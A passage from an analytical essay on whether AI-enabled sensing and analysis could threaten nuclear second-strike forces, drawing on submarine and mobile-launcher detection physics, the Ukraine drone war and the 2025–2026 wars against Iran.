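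At 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine raises no detectable surface waves. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deep for months, so they can usually avoid detection by radar that looks for these waves. A better AI model would not help, because the radar image would contain no trace of the submarine. Pimpale is more hopeful about detecting the turbulence from a submarine's propeller and the warm water from its reactor, but these too are easiest to detect when the submarine is shallow or moving fast.

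Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. It can detect even a stationary submarine, because light that bounces off the hull returns early. Pimpale puts its current reach at about 200 metres of depth and mentions Chinese work towards 500. That goal is very hard to reach because water weakens light exponentially. If every 50 metres of depth cut the returning light to a tenth, going from 200 to 500 metres would cut it a millionfold.

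Cloud and sea ice block the laser. Pimpale points out that an attacker can wait for good weather. If each of ten submarines independently had clear sky above it half the time, all ten would be under clear sky at once for about nine hours a year. That might be enough for a patient attacker, but all ten would also have to be shallow enough for the laser to reach during those hours, and a navy that knew about the lasers could send some under the ice.

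Other signals fade faster with distance. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, so a detector must be eight times as sensitive to reach twice as far. Ordinary detectors work at a few hundred metres, though a superconducting one that China developed in 2017 could reportedly work at 6 kilometres. Pimpale's most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that every reactor emits and no shield can stop. But neutrinos pass through detectors almost as easily as through shields, and their flux falls with the square of the distance, so a detector 20 kilometres from a reactor receives a millionth of what it would receive at 20 metres.

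Underwater drones could carry sensors close enough for some of these methods to work. They could also trail a submarine from port. A submarine that has been found is in serious danger because it is slow. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles. At 5 knots, the submarine would need more than 20 minutes to travel that far from where the drone reported it. But if the drone lost contact for a day, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres.

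Keeping contact with a submarine is difficult for a small drone. Batteries run down, diesel engines are noisy, and in a small hull the sensors sit close to the motor. Most drones can communicate covertly only over short distances. AI would help most with steering and deciding what to do when information is unclear, and Pimpale suggests powering the drones with small nuclear sources. The submarine can also lead its pursuer past friendly warships or sensors, a tactic Soviet crews called "delousing".

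Pimpale accepts that none of these methods is decisive alone and relies on combining them. But the methods would tend to fail together, because a submarine that stays slow and deep is harder to find by sound, wake or lidar.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile missile launchers are large vehicles on land, where cameras and radar can detect them. The United States, China and Russia all use the hunt for them as a model for building AI, cyber operations and data analysis into their kill chains, according to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). The main difficulty is that a sighting soon goes out of date. A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t may be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². At 50 km/h, the circle grows as follows:

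| Time since last sighting | Farthest possible distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 km | about 55 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 8 km | about 220 sq km |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | about 1,960 sq km |
| 4 hours | 200 km | about 126,000 sq km |

The circle is an upper limit, because launchers can't drive everywhere. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons and could use only certain roads. If analysts saw one on a mountain road without turnings, they could be fairly sure it was still somewhere on that road. But a launcher can keep moving until the attacker's weapon arrives. A land-based missile takes up to about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so even if the attacker fired while watching the launcher, the launcher could be anywhere in the 1,960 square kilometres when the warhead landed, unless the attacker could redirect the warhead in flight. If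 one warhead could wreck a launcher anywhere within 50 square kilometres, the attacker would need at least 40 to cover the circle. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes, and five warheads could then be enough.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could track China's DF-31 launchers persistently. He still concluded that their survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads.

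Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that both occur together about 30% of the time over land. Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can photograph a given place about six times a day on average. Radar can cover the dark and cloudy hours. One kind, synthetic aperture radar, builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along the satellite's path and is best for parked vehicles. Another detects movement from a slight shift in the frequency of the echo. A launcher moving at 50 km/h has only about a five-hundredth of the satellite's speed, so the shift is hard to pick out, and it disappears when the launcher stops. Both kinds view the ground at an angle, so mountains can hide a valley from them.

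Continuous coverage takes many satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 satellites that would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

Small radar satellites have cut the price of surveying a square kilometre by half at most. Companies now build them for $5–10 million each, at most a hundredth of the price of a large satellite in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, costing $0.5–1 billion. A swarm of small satellites does, however, pass overhead more often and is harder to destroy. Pimpale estimates that radar satellites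 now pass over a region about every 30 minutes. The United States plans a 2028 launch for the first satellites in a constellation that will track moving vehicles.

Aircraft get much closer, but flying over a rival's territory violates its airspace in peacetime, and its air defences may shoot them down in war. Each aircraft sees only what is in its line of sight, so the leader would need dozens. Sensors disguised as rocks could watch a road even if it was covered, but each would monitor only a short stretch. Someone would also have to plant them deep inside the rival's territory, and if guards found one, they would search for the rest.

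Radio signals can reveal a mobile launcher's location because it rarely travels alone. Long and Green list a command vehicle, a support vehicle, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle that accompany it, all of which may use radio. Analysts can locate the source of a transmission using satellites that receive it from different positions, although reports on one US Navy system suggest an accuracy of only several kilometres. Decoded messages can give a much more precise location if analysts already know which clearing a code name refers to. A unit that keeps silent or plugs into a buried cable sends no radio signals to intercept.

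### Soviet and Iraqi launchers

The United States has tried to hunt mobile missiles on a large scale before. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme against Soviet mobile missiles. A declassified history of the National Security Agency, cited by Long and Green, gives the goal as the ability to destroy at least 50–75% of the force, so an attack that met it could still have left a quarter to a half of the launchers intact. How close the programme came to that goal is still secret, and censors blacked out the two pages of the history that describe the agency's part in it. The government also funded a stealthy drone to watch the launchers, but the Cold War ended before it entered service.

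In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green call this a misleading comparison for nuclear forces, though many analysts have taken it as proof that mobile missiles are safe. The Americans had not identified the launch sites and hiding places before the war. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which may be too slow for a nuclear force. A Scud weighed less than half as much as an SS-25 and was easier to move and hide. The aircraft carried conventional bombs, as did those that later hunted Iranian launchers, so they needed to know a launcher's position much more exactly than a nuclear attacker would.

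These are good reasons not to treat the Scud hunt as proof that nuclear launchers would survive, but they do not show that an attacker would find the launchers. A government that accepted slower retaliation could use landlines and couriers too. The evidence of American success against Soviet launchers consists mostly of hints in partly declassified documents.

### Would AI change the result?

Scholars were debating whether missile submarines and mobile missiles could stay hidden before the current AI boom. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that states had protected their arsenals by hardening and concealment, but that accurate weapons had undercut hardening and better sensors had undercut concealment. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that the article gave no technically valid basis for this judgment about American missile submarines.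 The physics of slow, deep submarines supports their objection. Lieber and Press's argument is stronger for mobile launchers, but MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, found that simple changes in how crews operate could keep the launchers survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, shifted the debate to cost by arguing that the sensors and interceptors needed for a disarming strike are physically possible but have always been too expensive. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and cut the leader's costs tenfold while its rival's stayed the same. A defender that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending race, but it wins if the interceptor costs $100,000.

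That example depends on costs falling a hundredfold, since a tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. Pimpale's own figures for two rocket companies suggest that even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales take about another 21%. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

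Pimpale replies that much of the production cost is really engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. Savings on such components could be very large, but savings on fuel, factories and launch crews would probably be smaller. Pimpale says his biggest uncertainty about submarine detection is the step from prototype to mass production.

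His case also depends on speed. He thinks a leader could field the sensors for finding submarines in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven even if AI did nearly all the design. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger by imagining that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed.

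This is a fair warning about ships that must serve for decades. But a navy can change a submarine's depth, speed and patrol area without building a new one, and faster research will not make a slow, deep submarine raise waves. An army can adapt its launchers even faster. Pimpale estimates that a state could cover remote roads with metal mesh and cloth within weeks or months, blocking both radar and cameras. The leader might then use lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking from the covered roads, and the rival might seal them or switch to electric power. Pimpale is right that this would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive one tied to a few roads, but the leader still might not know where on those roads the launchers were.

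A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid much of the search. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison and many of their submarines in port, so only a few submarines would be hidden, though these are the hardest targets to find. If there were four, and the leader had a 0.95 probability of finding each, its chance of finding all four would be 81%. The plan would also require the rival to keep its peacetime habits while the leader launched large numbers of satellites, and Pimpale expects that a state worried about its submarines might start keeping launchers on patrol.

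Pimpale relies on missile defence to stop whatever the search misses. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming the interceptors fail independently. One fully loaded submarine could launch many times that many warheads. He therefore proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. So many are needed because they circle the Earth, and only a few would be near enough to a launch during the minutes when the rocket is burning. FPRI (2026) studied interceptors for the American Golden Dome programme and judged that they would provide an "expensive yet brittle defense" that a rival could easily circumvent.

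Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think second-strike forces will probably survive. They agree that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search, but the attacker must still find submarines and launchers at the same moment. The rival also has cheap ways to make the attacker less certain where they are, including netting, decoys and faster launchers. If a launcher drives 40% faster, the area it could have reached in a given time nearly doubles. They also told their interviewer, Rodriguez, that nobody can rehearse a complete first strike against the real targets, so a president would have to trust an untested system. They think very fast AI progress would give rivals less time to adapt but would not remove the physical limits.

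They do describe one way in which AI could catch a rival unprepared. A rival can see new satellites and sensor networks and respond to them, but it can't see better analysis of data that a state already collects, so it may not know that it needs to change anything. That would make premise 4 much easier to meet. Better analysis would work best against mobile launchers, because the United States probably already has more images and intercepts than its analysts can study. A model that learned each brigade's habits from them might locate a good part of the force before its commanders noticed. It would have less data on submarines, since one that spent its patrol in the deep ocean may have left no trace in any archive.

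## When both sides can see: the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of mutual transparency, in which each side can see the other. By 2026 the Russian and Ukrainian armies faced each other along more than 1,200 kilometres of front, and both used drones to watch most of what moved there. The fighting tests premise 3, that software can turn traces into correct and timely knowledge, on targets much easier to find than a missile submarine. It also tests premise 5, that a state can use such knowledge to win, but against an enemy that can see too, and so far neither army has won that way.

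### How the armies watch each other

Satellites cover the most ground. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial satellites passed over a given area hours apart in 2022, but only minutes apart by 2025. In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity paid for the army to use a radar satellite owned by the company ICEYE. Russia has allegedly used commercial satellite images too.

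Nearer the front, drones provide most of the surveillance. Halem, in *Can the Russia-Ukraine War Transition to Maneuver Warfare?*, says steady drone reconnaissance reaches 30 to 50 kilometres behind the enemy's line. Long-range drones patrol roads and depots, while small ones hover over trenches and tree lines. Many of the small ones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera, so the same drone can find and kill a soldier. The video often travels over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine had about 5,000 Starlink terminals in the spring of 2022 and as many as 200,000 by October 2025.

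Ukrainian units share their findings through Delta, a battle-management system that grew out of volunteers' work after Russia's first invasion in 2014. It combines drone video, satellite pictures, electronic intelligence, acoustic sensors and soldiers' reports on one map. Ukraine collects tens of terabytes of such data a day, and the software spends much of its time filtering it. AI picks out possible targets, and it can steer a drone through the last seconds of an attack when jamming cuts the pilot's link. One Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, can recognise up to 64 types of military target by itself. Kostiuk and colleagues stress that people still decide whether to kill.

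All this has greatly shortened the kill chain. A Ukrainian program called Armor aims to cut the time needed to coordinate fire from more than 25 minutes to between five and seven. With satellite links, some units go from detection to strike in less than five minutes. Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, says in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that this sometimes takes only seconds.

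Suppose a vehicle has to cross 20 kilometres of watched ground at 30 km/h, which takes 40 minutes. A defender that needs 25 minutes for each strike can complete one in that time. If each strike takes five minutes, the defender can complete eight, as long as it keeps the vehicle in view and has enough drones or shells.

### Why this favours the defender

To break through a defended line, an attacker needs much more force at one point than the defender has there. It must gather artillery to suppress the defenders, infantry to take their positions and armoured vehicles to drive through the gap. Drones or satellites will probably detect this build-up. The defending commander can then direct fire at the formation from a wide area and break it up, often before it meets any enemy troops. Halem thinks small drones are unlikely to destroy a modern tank alone, but they can immobilise it so that other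 weapons can destroy it.

The defender is visible too, but it has less need to move or gather. Its soldiers can hold a cellar or a covered trench by staying put, and its drones can fly to wherever the attack comes.

Simple arithmetic shows why attackers have stopped moving in columns. Suppose each vehicle has a 10% chance of being spotted on its way to the front. If 20 vehicles travel separately, the defender will spot two on average. If they travel together, the defender has an 88% chance of spotting at least one, and so finding all 20.

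The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, uses the term "kill zone" for the strip along the front where drones are so numerous that any soldier or vehicle is at elevated risk. ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that this zone extends 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line and is still expanding. At the time, neither army had been able to mass enough infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the line for a large breakthrough.

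Russia has adapted by making its assault groups smaller. In Hvylya's interview *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, the military analyst Michael Kofman said that in 2025 Russia replaced groups of six to eight men with platoons whose members advanced alone or in pairs, some guided by a small drone overhead. Russian units also tried to cross the kill zone quickly on motorcycles, golf carts and buggies, until better Ukrainian drones made that too dangerous as well.

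Since 2025 Russia has attacked mainly by infiltration. Soldiers, usually one to three at a time, slip between Ukrainian positions through woods, ruins and underground passages, then wait at an agreed point in the rear. Once about a squad has gathered, it attacks a strongpoint. Russian and Ukrainian posts are now mixed together along the front, with no continuous line on either side. At the end of November 2026, a Ukrainian brigade near Lyman was still reporting infiltrators in groups of two to four (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*).

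Infiltration is a slow way to take ground and requires many troops. Russian forces needed 21 months to advance the 39 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, an average of about 60 metres a day, and committed at least 170,000 troops to the effort.

### What stays hidden

Zagorodnyuk describes "near-perfect visibility", while ISW calls the battlefield only "partially transparent". The two descriptions are easier to reconcile given that visibility depends on the target. Drones are very likely to spot a tank column on a road in clear weather, but a man lying under a tree has a fairly good chance of going unnoticed.

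Bad weather helps the attacker hide. A senior Ukrainian officer, cited in ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025), said that 30 to 40 Russians at a time could infiltrate Pokrovsk in rain or fog, but no more than ten in clear weather. By late October 2025, at least 250 had got in. Russian commanders seem to plan around the forecast. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 14, 2025* (2025) checked two mechanized assaults that month against weather records and found that it rained during both.

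Fog does not hide everything. On 13 November 2026 it covered part of the Donetsk region for nine hours and halved Ukrainian drone sorties (Axe, 2026, *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways*). Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 Russian troops hit that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). But the Ukrainians still spotted one armoured column nine miles from the contested area, and it "never stood a chance", according to Axe.

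Summer leaves also provide cover. In August 2025 Russian infantry advanced almost 20 kilometres past the town of Dobropillia. The Kyiv Independent reports that they moved through thick foliage, where drones could hardly detect them, and kept going instead of stopping to fight for Ukrainian positions. Wavell Room's *Battle of the Dobropillia salient 12 August* (2026) says the breakthrough seemed to surprise both sides, although Russia had spent months moving almost all the brigades of one army into the area. An army can track brigades and still fail to foresee where a few hundred men will find a gap. Russia failed in much the same way before the Kursk incursion of 2024.

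Some attackers avoid the drones by going underground. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that Ukraine's 2026 offensives included a 15-kilometre underground assault, according to UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. Both armies also set out decoys, so some of the targets that drones spot are fake.

### What caused the stalemate

The front has moved little since November 2022, when Ukraine retook the part of the Kherson region west of the Dnipro river. The stalemate began before drones were nearly as common as they are now, though many people blame drones for it. Ukraine committed between 12 and 20 brigades to its southern offensive in 2023 and gained almost no territory. Dense Russian minefields forced its vehicles into narrow cleared lanes, where artillery, missiles and helicopters could hit them.

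Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that year in *Back in the Trenches* that little of this was new. Tank losses in Ukraine were comparable to those of the world wars. Offensives had succeeded against thin defences, as in the Kharkiv region in 2022, and failed against deep, well-prepared ones backed by reserves. In his view, results depended more on how well troops used cover, dispersed and coordinated their weapons than on the new technology they faced.

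Shortages matter too. ISW says Ukraine built its "wall of drones" partly because it lacked soldiers and equipment. Its line is thinly held, and Russia infiltrates through the gaps. Halem says Ukraine has too few trained staff officers to run large operations, while Russia has more men but trains them badly. Kofman said some Russian assault troops get about two weeks of training. Halem also thinks the Kremlin is content with slow gains and has not demanded a real breakthrough. If so, the lack of one is partly a political choice.

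Air defence is another possible cause. Western armies expect their aircraft to clear the way for a ground attack, but neither side's aircraft can fly freely over the front. Zagorodnyuk doubts that control of the higher airspace would be enough, since thousands of drones would still fly below it.

Fog helps to separate these explanations. The minefields, the number of soldiers and the quality of the staff officers don't change between a clear day and the foggy day after it, yet infiltrating groups can be three or four times as large in the fog. Transparency must therefore have some effect of its own. But fog also grounds armed drones, so the comparison can't show how much of the attackers' gain comes from being unseen and how much from being harder to hit.

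The fog assaults also show that visibility only partly explains whether an attack succeeds. On 13 November 2026 Russia sent three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten light vehicles towards the village of Hruzke. Some of the armour got close to the Ukrainian line, but the infantry dismounted several kilometres short of it and the attack failed, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Intensifies Offensive on Donbas Fortress Belt, Losing More Equipment* (2026). At Pokrovsk, ISW concluded that bad weather had helped the Russians but was not decisive. It gave more weight to months of drone strikes on Ukrainian supply roads, and thought Russia could not have advanced without a huge commitment of men and equipment.

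Surveillance probably explains why neither army can gather a large force near the front. The older causes help explain why the small forces that do get through rarely go much further. Nobody can say precisely how much each cause contributes, partly because the casualty figures are poor. Zagorodnyuk says drone units cause more than 80% of Russian casualties. A common estimate for drones' share of all casualties is 70%. But in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, the analyst Rob Lee, who had interviewed officers from more than 15 units near the front, warned against statistics with no clear source.

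### Blinding the other side in 2026

The stalemate loosened somewhat in 2026, after both armies put more effort into hitting targets well behind the front. Russia did so first. In 2025 its elite drone unit, Rubikon, hunted vehicles on Ukrainian supply roads, often with drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable and so could not be jammed. Ukrainian soldiers had to walk the last 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes how Russia extended the campaign in January 2026 by fitting Starlink terminals to large numbers of drones. On 1 February SpaceX cut off Russian users, and Russian drone crews had to switch to more conspicuous antennas, which made the crews easier to find and hit.

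Ukraine had already begun to attack the people and equipment that let Russia see. From late 2025 it stepped up strikes on air-defence radars and drone crews, and on one day in May 2026 its drone forces targeted 117 launch positions. It also acquired the Hornet, a cheap attack drone with a range of 150 kilometres. Ukrainian drones hit fuel tankers and other military vehicles more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Russia would need many more radars, interceptors and mobile teams to defend against such strikes, and one Russian military blogger thought Russia was unlikely to adapt within six to twelve months.

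With fewer Russian drones in the air, Ukrainian armour could move again. In March 2026, Ukrainian vehicles reached 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the Oleksandrivka sector. A Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine flew 300 to 400 drones at once over one small area during the same counterattacks. Russia's average advance fell from 9.76 square kilometres a day a year earlier to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, and in April it lost more ground than it took. ISW credits better planning as well as the drones, and notes that the counterattacks began at least three days before the Starlink cutoff. Delta, which every Ukrainian unit has had to use since August 2025, contributed to that planning.

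ISW expected Russia to find countermeasures eventually, and by the autumn the fighting had gone both ways. Meduza's *The outcome of the battle for Donbas* (2026) reported in October that Russian troops had broken through between Dobropillia and Kramatorsk, a crisis possibly worse than the one in August 2025. Further north, a Ukrainian offensive had pushed a Russian army back across the Siverskyi Donets river. Zoria's *Ukraine stabilized the Sloviansk front after months of Russian offensives* (2026) reported that reinforcements and a new commander then steadied the front east of Sloviansk. This suggests that soldiers and leadership still matter a great deal on a watched battlefield.

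Attacks across open ground remained very dangerous, even for machines. When Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Russia used more armour that autumn, and Ukraine reported destroying 34 armoured combat vehicles on 14 November, the highest daily figure since October 2025. At the end of the month, Ukrainian troops repelled another armoured attack over frozen ground in the Huliaipole sector (Rannou, 2026, *Ukraine repels Russian mechanized assault in Zaporizhzhia Oblast, military says*).

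### If only one side could see

Halem points out that the United States won three quick conventional victories between 1991 and 2003, when it alone had a force-wide network of sensors and precision weapons. Its enemies could not find and strike its columns the way drones now find and strike Russian and Ukrainian ones. If only one army could see, it could gather for an attack and break up any enemy attempt to do the same. The advantage that transparency now gives the defender would go to that army, whether it was attacking or defending.

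Those American victories do not show how much of the advantage came from seeing, because the United States also controlled the air and had much better trained troops than Iraq. Ukraine's counterattacks in early 2026 are a more modest test, between armies closer in strength. Ukraine could briefly see much better than Russia in a few places, and it used the opportunity to move armour several kilometres forward. But in May ISW still judged that neither side could carry out a large-scale manoeuvre.

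The war also suggests that better analysis alone would not give an AI leader this kind of advantage on a battlefield. Russia did not need to match Delta to stop Ukrainian columns, because cheap drones showed it enough of the 20 or 30 kilometres in front of its troops. To make transparency one-sided, the leader would have to destroy the laggard's drones, kill their crews or cut their communications, and then prevent the laggard from regaining its view of the battlefield. The United States and Israel came much closer to doing this in their wars against Iran.

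## When one side can see: the wars against Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, and American bombers also struck Iran's nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, starting a war that was still going on in early December. In both wars the attackers could watch much of Iran from the air and from inside its computer networks, while Iran saw far less of them. The two wars are therefore the nearest recent test of one-sided transparency, and they bear most on premise 5, that a state can use its knowledge to disarm or coerce a rival. The test was fairly easy for the attackers, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and no modern air force.

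Israel began the 2025 war by blinding Iran's air defences with cyber attacks, drones and precision weapons aimed at their radars. "We took their eyes first," an intelligence official says in The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*. Israel lost no manned aircraft in that war, according to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, and armed Israeli drones stayed over parts of Iran day and night. In 2026, American cyber attacks likewise cleared the way for the first air strikes.

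Iran could still gather some intelligence. In 2025 it hacked security cameras in Jerusalem to check damage that Israeli censors had kept off the air, and it bought photographs of missile defences. It also needed little intelligence to hit large, fixed bases. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. American and allied forces had intercepted most of the weapons Iran fired, but they never detected that drone, according to an Army report described in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

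### Tracking the leaders

Two Israeli agencies did most of the collection. Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, recruited people inside the regime. Unit 8200, the army's signals and cyber unit, broke into thousands of Iranian systems, including street cameras and payment platforms. Iran had routed its internet traffic through central hubs so that it could cut citizens off, but the hubs also carried officials' messages, and Unit 8200 got into them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* adds that the unit reached databases listing where Iranian leaders would go in an attack or an uprising.

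Tehran's traffic cameras show how a trivial source can become useful. Israel had hacked nearly all of them years earlier, and one happened to show where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars near Pasteur Street, where Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had his offices. Software added each man's address, working hours, route to work and usual passenger to a file, building what intelligence officers call a pattern of life.

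Suppose a guard's car is parked in the street on 90% of the days when the leader is in the building, and on 30% of other days. Seeing the car triples the odds that the leader is inside. Seeing five such cars would multiply the odds by 243 if each gave independent evidence. The cars of guards who share a rota don't give independent evidence, so the real gain would be smaller.

Israeli officials say that a new, classified AI platform searched all this data for clues to where the leaders were and how they behaved. They call it one of the most important advances in espionage of the past decade. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who now directs Iran research at an Israeli institute, said Israel had always been able to get the data but previously could not process it. That is a gain in usable information, as the earlier section on inference uses the term. Israel also used social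 network analysis, which treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. This could reveal an obscure aide who connected several commanders and was easier to follow than any of them.

It is hard to judge how much the AI contributed. The officials who praised it spoke anonymously and had reason to make Iran feel watched. Access also came first and took much longer. A former Mossad official dates the effort to 2001, when Prime Minister Ariel Sharon told the agency to make Iran its priority. The campaign therefore supports premise 3, on analysis, only for a state that has already met premise 2, on collection.

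### The killing of Khamenei

For much of the year before the 2026 war, Israel tracked Khamenei's almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers. Officials had discussed bombing one before the June 2025 war, but Israel and the United States had agreed to put Iran's nuclear programme first. The 2026 war plan included an opening strike on the group. Shortly before the attack, Israel learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning, and the attackers changed their timetable to match.

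Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that an important target is where the air force is about to strike. Intercepts and cameras showed officials on their way to the compound. The CIA also had a human source who confirmed the meeting, according to The Irish Times, and a human source is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as phone intercepts. Israel also disrupted about a dozen mobile phone masts nearby so that anyone calling the guards to warn them would get a busy signal.

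Israeli jets then fired as many as 30 precision weapons at the compound. They killed Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the force that protects the regime and runs its missiles) and others. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, the opening strikes killed about 40 officials.

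The success also depended on a mistake by the victims. Khamenei had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached, and Israeli planners expected the leaders to go underground once a war began. Israeli officials had known where he would be, but four weeks later they still could not explain why he had stayed above ground when talks had broken down and an American fleet was close by. His son Mojtaba was badly injured but survived, partly because he had stepped out into a garden, and became the next supreme leader.

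Israel repeatedly found other leaders. In June 2025 it killed the general in charge of Iran's wartime headquarters and, four days later, his replacement. That same month, a missile changed course in flight as its target, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, moved from his office to a nearby flat. By late March 2026 the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed since the war began. The count is Israel's own and depends on whom Israel calls senior, but one careless meeting could not explain nearly so many deaths.

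Iran's countermeasures had mixed results. The regime suspected that phones had given leaders away, so it restricted guards from using them on duty. This hindered Israel only briefly, because the guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. A simpler precaution, meeting online, protected the Assembly of Experts in early March. Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of members to discuss who should succeed Khamenei, but none was hurt. An Israeli defence official later said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the members. The strike failed either way, because the assembly went on to choose Mojtaba Khamenei.

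### Counting the missiles

An attacker needs only one good opportunity to kill a leader and can wait for it, but to disarm a country it has to find nearly every weapon. Missiles also can't be tracked through phones or daily routines, as people can. Israel did much better against Iran's launchers than the coalition had against Iraq's Scuds in 1991. In June 2025, its armed drones found and struck many Iranian launchers, in some cases shortly before they could fire. But a large part of Iran's missile force survived both wars.

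The first detailed estimates of what Iran had left in 2026 came in early April, after five weeks of bombing. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported an American estimate and a much lower Israeli one. Ynet's *US intelligence* added a figure that Israeli ministers had heard that week. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* reported classified American assessments from early May. In mid-November, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* relayed a newer estimate from The Wall Street Journal.

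| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | What Iran still had |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | US intelligence | About half its launchers, perhaps including buried ones |
| Early April | Israeli military officials | 20–25% of its launchers, leaving out buried ones |
| Early April | Briefing to Israeli ministers | 300 to 400 ballistic missiles |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles; 30 of 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz usable |
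| Mid-November | US intelligence | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles |

Some of these weapons survived. Iran had spent decades digging tunnels and enlarging caves for its launchers, and when crews came out, they often fired and moved before aircraft could find them.

Iran recovered others after the attackers had trapped them underground. The United States knew where many of the underground bases were, but it had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy them all and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. So it bombed the entrances shut, and American and Israeli aircraft hunted the bulldozers that Iran sent to reopen them. But by early May Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile storage and launch sites. Better intelligence would have made little difference, because the attackers were limited by their supply of bombs.

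New production added to the total. In November an intelligence estimate put Iran's capacity at about 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite the damage to its factories. If Iran had kept up that rate since early May, it would have built about 300.

The estimates cannot show whether Iran's stockpile has grown since the spring. The Jerusalem Post notes that 1,500 missiles is more than half the estimated pre-war stock, which puts that estimate below 3,000. Seventy per cent of that is at most 2,100, and 300 new missiles would raise it to at most 2,400, minus whatever Iran has fired or lost since the spring. A range of 1,500 to 2,500 could therefore mean a larger stockpile than in May or a much smaller one.

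The two American figures for launchers, half in April and 70% in May, also do not prove that Iran rebuilt a fifth of its force in a month. If the April figure already included buried launchers, digging them out would not have raised the total. Iran may have repaired some damaged launchers, or analysts may have decided that their earlier estimate was too low. The May figure also covers only mobile launchers. Different definitions also explain much of the gap between the American and Israeli counts in April. One count includes launchers behind blocked entrances, which cannot fire today but may be back in use next month, and the other excludes them.

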